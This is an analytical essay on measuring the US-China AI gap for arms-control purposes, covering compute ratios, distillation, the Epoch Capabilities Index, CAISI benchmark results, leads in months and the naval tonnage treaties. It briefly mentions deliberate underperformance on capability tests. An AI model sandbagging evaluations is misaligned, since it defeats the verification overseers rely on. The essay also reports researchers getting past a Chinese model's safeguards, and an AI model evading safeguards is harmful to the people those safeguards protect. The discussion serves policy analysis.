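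In a joint advisory in September, the FBI and two other American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing models and named six of the companies, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry instead called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

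Both governments may be partly right. Distillation is common, and Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the American companies' complaint was about breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. No one yet knows how much Chinese models gained from distillation. CNAS, which regards it as a serious threat, says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, and this may be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers concentrated on them.

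### Do chips decide anyway?

Some people conclude that parity in hardware is meaningless because skill and data determine what the hardware produces. Others conclude that skill and data spread so quickly that chips decide the outcome. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes close to the second view. It grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and plenty of data, but calls each of these inputs irrelevant without enough compute. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for export controls, so it has a stake in the argument. Chips are likewise useless without people and data.

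The real disagreement is over how much more of each input would add. A simple model from economics treats a country's research output as

output = researchers^a × compute^(1 − a),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of researchers. Let country A have five times country B's compute, as before, and let B have twice as many equally good researchers. If a is 0.2, A produces 3.2 times as much research as B. At 0.5 the figure is 1.6, and at 0.8 it is 0.8, so B leads. Nobody knows the right value of a. But equalising the chips would change the result at any value below 1, so it is wrong to call hardware parity meaningless, although it would not make the two countries' research equal.

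The opposite conclusion holds only if the follower learns the leader's methods before the leader finds better ones. The evidence on researchers and distillation suggests that Chinese laboratories often do. But the American government is trying to close some of the channels through which know-how spreads, and companies can publish less. If both sides accepted a chip ratio while know-how moved freely, the follower might no longer find it acceptable five years later.

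Distillation also weakens the link between a country's chips and its models, because part of the computation behind a distilled model ran on the rival's chips. A follower can build on what it copies, and Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation improves the starting point for developing later models. Scott Bessent, however, said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Because of distillation, a hardware count is a better guide to how much AI each country can run than to how far apart their best models are.

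### When AI does the research

AI that does research would let a country make up for a shortage of researchers with chips. Suppose A has 5,000 human researchers and B has 10,000. Each country then uses a tenth of its chips to run AI researchers as good as the human ones, each needing 10 H100e. A has 10 million H100e, so it can run 100,000 AI researchers, while B has 2 million and can run 20,000. Counting both humans and AI, A now has 105,000 researchers and B has 30,000, so A has gone from half as many as B to 3.5 times as many. Even if researchers matter as much as in the case where B led (a = 0.8), A now produces about 3.8 times as much research as B.

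As the number of AI researchers grows, human headcount matters less and the ratio of the two states' researchers gets closer to the ratio of their chips, which strengthens the case for counting hardware. The example assumes that an AI researcher can do everything a human one can, including choosing which experiments are worth running. If people still have to make those choices, the number of good human researchers could limit how useful the extra AI is.

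China could also get research labour from American models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use these models to speed up their own AI research, so some of the AI systems doing their research may run on American chips. The quality of the models matters as well as their number. If A's AI researchers were twice as productive as B's, A would have twice as much research labour with equal chips.

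## Measuring what the models can do

A state worries about its rival's chips, methods, data and researchers mainly because of the models they produce, so negotiators could base a treaty on tests of the models rather than on these inputs. A government worried about automated cyberattacks fears a model that can carry them out, whether the developer used more computing power, a better algorithm or answers copied from someone else's model. A test score reflects all of these, so negotiators would not have to estimate an efficiency factor, decide which country a rented chip counts towards, or guess how much a team's experience is worth.

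The AI Futures Project wants the US government to track the leading domestic companies' models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that merges many benchmarks into one score, and to adjust the companies' research compute in response. It also raises the possibility of letting companies use AI for AI research only if the AI scores below a set ECI value. The group would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly and considers the pace of AI progress an imperfect proxy for it, but a capability score is a closer proxy for risk than a chip count is.

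### Building one index from many tests

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it distinguishes only the models in between. Laboratories also report results on different tests. According to Epoch AI, the ECI addresses both problems by combining 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues adapted the method to AI benchmarks in the 2025 study that also estimated algorithmic progress.

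The method gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. By the formula, X's ability is about 14 points above the first test's difficulty and equal to the second's, so the second test is about 14 points harder. Model Y has taken only the second test and scored 80%, which puts it about 14 points above X. Y should therefore score about 94% on the first test.

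Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and gives each ability a 90% uncertainty range. The calculation uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute, so the ECI can be used to check the input measures.

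### What a point means

To fix the scale, Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The value of a point in test results depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
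| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The record ECI score is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How large this five-point gap in ability looks depends on the test's difficulty. By the formula, both models should score over 99% on ARC-AGI, less than half a percentage point apart. On a new test with the same slope and a difficulty of 170, Fable 5.2 should score 70% and Astra 45%.

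Five points is about 3% of Fable 5.2's score of 174, but that percentage isn't meaningful because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 30 and 50, Fable 5.2 would score 74, and the same five points would be about 7%.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version of the method. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST calls it CAISSI in recent notices. CAISI fits individual questions or tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives them all the same slope, so a lead of 400 points on its scale always multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

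### Three per cent behind, or one-fourteenth of the odds

The best Chinese models trail their American rivals by around 3%, the smallest gap on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026). The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, before DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September.

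American government testers found a much wider gap in the spring. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point lead means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. CAISI published this result in May, the same month that Bloomberg Intelligence published its 9% figure, so Chinese companies' progress over the summer cannot fully explain the difference.

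Much of the difference in results could come from the difficulty of the tests. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, odds 14 times as high give GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. If the task is so easy that DeepSeek V4 succeeds 99% of the time, the same odds ratio gives GPT-5.5 a 99.9% chance. An average over many easy tasks would therefore make the two models look almost equal.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains gaps of both sizes. In July it compared GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with three American ones:

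| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Best American score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
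| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |

The average gap is 1.5 points across the maths tests alone and 35 points across the first three tests alone.

Developers also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it was level with the older GPT-5. A similar gap between the developer's results and outside tests appeared in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tallied the results that Moonshot itself had published for 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them,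 GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) a week after K3's launch, was much less favourable. In 41 attempts to exploit a flaw in a web browser's code, K3 never managed to run a program of its choice on the target. The best American models did so about 20 times.

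CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. But the selection could still favour American models, for example by giving a lot of weight to skills that American companies prioritise.

More recent figures show a narrower but still large gap in cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If these results are comparable with CAISI's from July, the gap on that benchmark fell from about 36 points to 24 in two months, although the American score also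 rose.

The people who quote these figures usually have an argument to make. China Daily is a state newspaper. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote of the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models in a November report warning that American businesses were adopting them. A treaty would need figures that both governments accepted even when the results did not suit them.

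### Which abilities to count

An overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. If cyber, software, science and maths each count for a quarter, the best American scores in CAISI's July table average 17 points higher than GLM-5.2's. The lead grows to 22 points if cyber counts for half and the other three share the rest, and shrinks to 12 if maths counts for half instead.

The AI Futures Project would concentrate on risky abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. That ability may be the most important one for rivals who fear that a lead will compound. Military skill is harder to include, because a realistic test of war planning would reveal what each army expects its AI to do. Two governments might therefore agree to test only cyber skills, which both already worry about.

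Cyber skill consists of several abilities. UK AISI tests specific skills separately from the ability to plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%. In a six-hour test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A treaty that measured only vulnerability discovery would have treated the two models as roughly equal.

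An index can also leave out an ability. CAISI's PUMaC and SMT maths tests, for example, use only problems without diagrams. If every test in an index were like these, the index could miss a large difference in how well two countries' models interpret images, which would matter for drones and surveillance.

Safeguards matter less in a comparison between states. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about criminals, but a government could order a company in its own country to remove the safeguards. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their outer layer of safeguards turned off, and a treaty's testers would probably have to do the same.

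### Who writes and keeps the questions

If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI, an American agency, wrote and keeps secret. Scores on secret questions are better evidence of ability, but the other side has to trust whoever wrote the questions. China and the United States would each have little reason to accept a score from the other's secret exam.

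The two governments could each write half of a large pool of questions and draw the exam from it at random on the day of the test. Each would still want to fill its half with tasks that suited its own models, so they would also have to agree in advance on the subjects and difficulty. Any questions that either side's developers had seen would be of little use in later tests.

Whether developers can see the test questions depends on where the model runs. CAISI downloaded the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on servers it controlled. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, which sent the questions to computers outside its control. The United States can therefore test China's open-weight models secretly and without permission, but China cannot do the same with closed American models. China might ask for better access in return for any agreement.

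### How much computation each answer may use

Extra inference can raise a model's score, so the score means little without a limit on computation. CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens for each PortBench task. Each token the model writes counts in full, each unique token it reads counts as 0.23, and each token of total input, including repeats, adds another 0.02. A model that writes 600,000 tokens and reads 5 million, of which 1 million are unique, uses 930,000 weighted tokens (600,000 + 230,000 + 100,000).

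Equal token limits do not mean equal computation, because a larger model performs more operations per token. A limit in dollars would favour cheap models instead. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The two sides would also have to agree on smaller details, such as the software that lets a model use tools and the wording of its instructions. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, more than the 3% gap China Daily reported.

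Any fixed limit also weakens the claim that a capability score accounts for hardware, because the score reflects the chips used to train the model but not how many its owner has to run it. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The most reliable American model succeeded in seven out of ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, 12 attempts would give it a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. A country with enough chips could partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders, and real ones might notice the failed attempts.

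### Best performance and consistent performance

Having 12 attempts helps an attacker, who needs to succeed only once, but it would not help a country that wanted AI to run a power grid, where one bad mistake can outweigh many successes. In the earlier example of an easy task, DeepSeek V4 succeeds 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.9%. If mistakes are independent, DeepSeek V4 has a 37% chance of completing 100 such tasks without a mistake, and GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance.

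The benchmark gap would be less than one percentage point, even though one country's model would be much more reliable in daily use. A treaty about cyberattacks should probably count a model's best result from many attempts. If the governments care more about who can deploy AI across an economy or an army, consistency is the better measure.

Two models can look equal when testers compare their best results but unequal when they compare success rates. K3 and the most reliable American model both completed the attack on the simulated network, but K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the American model in seven. Testers could report both measures by repeating every task. Measuring very high reliability would take many more runs, because a model that is right 99% of the time fails only once in 100 attempts on average.

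### Replacing old tests

All the American models in CAISI's July report scored 95% or more on the maths tests, so those tests can no longer detect much improvement. If a treaty's index kept them, the measured gap would shrink as the follower caught up on questions the leader could already answer.

The ECI can be used to estimate how long a test will stay useful. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model's score on ARC-AGI goes from 20% to 80% as its ECI score rises by about 13 points, so at that pace the best models would pass through the test's useful range in 11 months. Scores on WeirdML rise more gradually, so it would last about two and a half years. The tests with the steepest rise in scores are the best at separating two closely matched models, but a five-year treaty would need five or more generations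 of them.

To connect a new test to the old ones, testers have to run the same models on both. Each time they refit the scores to include the new results, the scores of models that have not changed can move. If a treaty set a ceiling at 160, a model with a score of 159 could become illegal because testers had added a benchmark on which it did well. Negotiators could avoid this by freezing each model's score on the day of its first test, but any errors in the score would then remain. Or they could set the limit on specific tasks, such as taking over a simulated network without help. Each side would understand such a limit, but it would cover only the dangers the drafters had thought of.

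### Unreleased models

The most serious difficulty is that testers can examine only the models they know about. Laboratories finish models before releasing them, and may never release some. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mostly to help them defend important software. CAISI was able to test it. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best generally available American model in the comparison, scored 40.7%. Measured by public models alone, the American lead over GLM-5.2 on that test would have been 19 points instead of 36.

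The effect varied by ability. On PortBench, Mythos Preview was only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and on the hacking puzzles it was behind. A rival therefore could not have accounted for the restricted model by adding a fixed amount to the public scores.

High scores are stronger evidence than low ones. A model that solves hard questions it has never seen must have the ability, but a low score may just mean that the state submitted a weaker model than its best. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Capability tests are therefore better for showing that a government has a strong model than for verifying that it has stayed under a treaty's ceiling, which requires evidence that no stronger model exists.

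Supporters of capability limits can reply that laboratories could admit inspectors. The AI Futures Project proposes this for American companies, with outside auditors who can test internal models as well as public ones. To inspect a rival state's laboratories, inspectors would need a list of every model and the records of every large training run. If a laboratory had used 10^27 FLOP but could show only a model typical of 10^25, it would have to explain how it had used the rest. This check would make a strong model harder to hide, but the treaty would then depend on training compute as well as capability. Governments might also exclude military models from the inspections.

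Even with full access, inspectors would find a violation only after it had happened, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run when it approached the limit. But a laboratory could improve the finished model after they left, so they would have to keep coming back.

The inspections could help a rival catch up, because an inspector who took the full answers home could use them for distillation. An exam of 1,000 tasks, at up to 1 million weighted tokens each, could generate as many as a billion weighted tokens. That is not far below 1.4 billion tokens, the low estimate for the exchanges DeepSeek allegedly had with Claude. The laboratory could keep the answers on its premises and let the inspectors leave with only the scores, but they would then have to do all their checking before they left.

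## Measuring the lead in months

Journalists and officials usually describe the race in months because a seven-month lag is much easier to understand than a five-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for anyone who hasn't studied the index. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, Ostrovsky (2026) reported in TIME that Chinese language models had lagged American ones by seven months on average. Lead time also works with any yardstick, whether for models, chips or factories, because it measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

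Measuring the lead in months also suits governments' concerns, because it shows how much time the leader would have to act. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, treats each month of American lead as a margin for safety, since two nearly level rivals would both drop their precautions. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### Estimates of the American lead

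| Source | Lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | ECI scores of American and Chinese models |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 4 to 8 months | The group's judgement |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Dan Wang's figure, with no method given |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | ECI scores of closed and open-weight models |

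The first three estimates look consistent, but they may not be independent. Only Epoch AI's is a measurement, and the other two could be based on it. The fourth compares closed models with open-weight ones from any country, though the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Estimates of a single model's lag can vary more than the table suggests. DeepSeek V4 was two months behind by its developer's figures, but CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, about nine months behind. Moonshot's figures imply a lag of less than two months for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks when, as scaling01 notes, that model was only 49 days old.

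Even if both sides accepted the scores, they would have to agree on which American model counts as the match. Suppose a Chinese model had scored 140 on the ECI in mid-April 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137, had come out seven months earlier, and its o1, which scored about 143, four months earlier. The Chinese model's lag would be seven months if matched to o1-mini and four if matched to o1. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores would give a lag of a little over five months.

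All these estimates depend on release dates. If American companies test their models for three months longer before release, the public lead will shrink by three months, even if their laboratories are as far ahead as before.

### From points to months

A score gap can also be converted directly:

lead in months = 12 × score gap ÷ yearly rise in the leader's score.

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals a six-month lead. That rate covers the period since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

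The result can jump overnight. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, or about four months. If the best Chinese model had been 7 points behind the old record, the American lead would have grown from six months to ten on the day of the release. A lead measured by release dates would not have changed that day, because the date on which an American model first reached the Chinese score would have been the same. It would grow only later, if China took longer than usual to reach 174.

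The two methods can give different results, as they did in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models. The average gap was four months by date and 8 points by score, but 8 points convert to about seven months, possibly because the leading models were improving faster than the long-run trend in early 2026. Gaining 8 points in four months would be a pace of 24 points a year.

Negotiators would also have to agree on the rate of progress used to convert points into months. Models without the reasoning step have improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 7-point gap would be 14 months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran from 142.6 to 147.3, which is about four months of progress at the faster rate. The index is therefore not precise enough for a treaty that allowed a lead of exactly six months.

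### From chips to years

Computing power grows by multiplication, so converting a ratio of chips into time takes logarithms:

lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g,

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year. If America has nine times China's compute and its total triples every year, it had China's present amount two years ago, because 3 × 3 = 9. Other plausible inputs give leads of between 16 and 31 months:

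| Ratio of compute | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 3 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 23 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 9 to 1 | 29 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 11 to 1 | 31 months | 26 months | 21 months |

This is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If g is instead the follower's own growth, the result is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present stock. If China's compute only doubled each year, China would need more than three years to cover a ninefold gap.

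The lead is therefore about six months in models and about two years in chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates the race into compute, models and applications, and a lead in months should be labeled with the one it describes.

The follower must be drawing on something besides its own chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If computing power tracks spending and grows threefold a year, that is a lead of about 25 months, far more than the gap between the two countries' models. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, expects the gap would be bigger without distillation. Analysts in Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (2026) think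 distillation is only part of the explanation, and the article also credits Chinese companies' efficiency.

### Which lead matters more

Writing for Forethought, Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, and that its lead of a few months in research matters much less. Parrack therefore thinks the United States can "pace" AI without seriously weakening its position. Pacing means running research below full speed while continuing to deploy existing models.

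A lead in models is easy to lose, because Chinese spies could erase much of it overnight by copying an American model file. American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state from doing this. Spies could not copy a data centre full of chips. Parrack adds that racing may gain less time than it seems to, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

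A country can use extra compute to do research faster as well as to run a larger AI workforce. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that the American laboratory therefore does research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. Research speeds up by less than the increase in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The estimated speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and models of AI research commonly assume that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

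The American laboratory could then match its rival's research speed with 29% of its compute. If it used 57%, twice as much as its rival, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety and security. Its advantage should grow as AI takes over more of the research, because more chips could then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept competing. The AI Futures Project built this into a scenario in which one Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one has 15% to 20%. By the square-root rule, the American project's research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese project's. Pooling would remove much of the American advantage without reversing it, even though the scenario assumes that China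 centralises almost everything within about a year and America barely centralises at all. The objection is stronger if CSIS is right that compute works like nuclear deterrence, in which a country needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival.

Export controls could also fail while America is slowing down. The Center for a New American Security calculated that the January 2026 export rule could give Chinese companies 890,000 Nvidia H200s, more than twice the number of chips that Chinese manufacturers expected to make that year. Nvidia has since stopped the sales, but the American government could encourage them again. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from 9 to 4.5, the American lead in chips would drop from 24 months to 16. The AI Futures Project thinks that America could keep a strong lead beyond 2035 if the controls are strictly enforced, and that the lead could be nearly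 gone by 2030 if they are not. Parrack's argument therefore depends on the controls, though the American government can at least influence them.

The last objection is that America might slow down too much and fall behind by accident. The AI Futures Project answers a similar worry by saying that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. An American laboratory that was three months behind but worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain 0.9 months each month and catch up in a little over three months. But the American government would have to notice in time, which is hard if the rival's best model is secret. The figure of 1.9 also depends on both sides having equally capable models. If better AI makes research much faster, the leading country might extend its lead even with fewer chips.

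### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A government considering a pause needs to know how long its rival would take to catch up, which can be much longer or shorter than the present lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue for asking what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, rather than how large it is now. The answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from America through distillation, smuggled chips, returning researchers and other channels.

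Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model. The follower advances in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × gap.

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month. The further behind the follower is, the more it has to copy. If the leader halts and the follower's own research stays constant, the follower draws level after

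catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Call the leader's progress in one month a unit, and let the follower be six units behind and keeping pace. It gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so u is 4 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as well:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | From diffusion | From own research | Monthly progress |
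|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. *America First*, a 2026 essay, argues similarly, without equations, that slowing American progress would probably slow Chinese laboratories too if they rely heavily on American models.

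However, the 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up over time, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. This share is sensitive to the assumed lag. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month one. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed.

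Diffusion may also be less smooth than the model assumes. A stolen AI model could close the whole gap at once, while a leader that kept its best models private would leave rivals less to distil.

The model is more useful for showing how catch-up time changes with the follower's own strength. In each row below the follower starts six months behind:

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
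|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader can catch up from six months behind in less than six months, because it repeats the leader's work with more computing power than the leader had at the time. If two countries agreed that a six-month lead was acceptable and the follower then acquired more chips, the same lead could give the leader about a third as much time to respond.

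Restricting diffusion helps the leader somewhat. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A follower that passes the leader may not stay ahead, because it no longer has anyone to copy. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader would regain the lead after restarting. A temporary lead would matter most if the follower could use it to do something irreversible.

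### When a month is worth more

A fixed lead in months is a stable definition of parity while progress is steady and the follower's sources of progress stay the same. If the best ECI score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a six-month lead is 7 points both this year and next.

A lead measured in months also stays stable when abilities grow by a constant multiple. scaling01 reports that AI models' time horizon, the length of software task they can handle, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead lets the leader's models handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the rival's models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would let them handle tasks 11 times as long.

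Gan assumes a much sharper acceleration in an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Because better AI speeds up AI research, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. In the model, a three-month lead would equal about 4% of the scale at the beginning of the period and about half of it at the end. A follower that had accepted being three months behind would therefore see the capability gap grow roughly twelvefold.

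The measure also fails if both countries pause AI development. Suppose they pause with China six months behind, and neither improves its models for two years. By the end, 30 months will have passed since America reached China's level, so the usual definition puts its lead at 30 months, although neither country has gained ground. Meanwhile, their stocks of chips will have kept growing. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumed research at that point would catch up in 5.7 months, compared with 12 at the start of the pause.

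Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by setting the gap in points instead of months. If progress then doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, an agreed gap of 7 points would shrink from six months to three. An agreed lead of six months would instead grow from 7 points to 14. A leader that expected progress to speed up would therefore want the gap set in months, while a follower that expected the same would want it set in points.

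## Whether one number can stand for strength: naval tonnage, 1922 to 1936

From 1922 to 1936 the leading naval powers limited their fleets by weight. *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It points out that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and that a research programme that broke a treaty would look just like one that obeyed it. The institute wants the United States to keep talking to China and set up crisis channels, but not to sign any limits.

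The institute relies on two precedents in which, it argues, the countries that kept their word lost out. Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s and built freely, while its former partners still had fleets planned around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history.

The naval treaties are a better test of a yardstick than the 1972 treaty, which was a total ban and so didn't require anyone to decide how much of one weapon equalled how much of another. Diplomats had to define tonnage before they could use it as a measure, and they still failed to make it work for every kind of ship.

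### What counted as a ton

A warship gets lighter during a voyage as it burns fuel and uses up stores. The obvious solution was to weigh every ship with an agreed share of its full load. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and carried far more fuel than, for example, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

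Suppose two navies each build a 35,000-ton battleship, and one needs 5,000 tons of fuel while the other needs 2,000. If fuel counts towards the 35,000 tons, the first has 30,000 left for guns, armour and everything else, and the second has 33,000. If it does not, both have 35,000, although the first must use some of that for bigger fuel tanks.

The Washington Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922, settled on "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for war, with its ammunition, food and drinking water, but "without fuel or reserve boiler feed water on board". No ship ever went to sea in that condition, but the definition suited the Americans and everyone could apply it.

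The treaty then set national totals for capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) and for aircraft carriers:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

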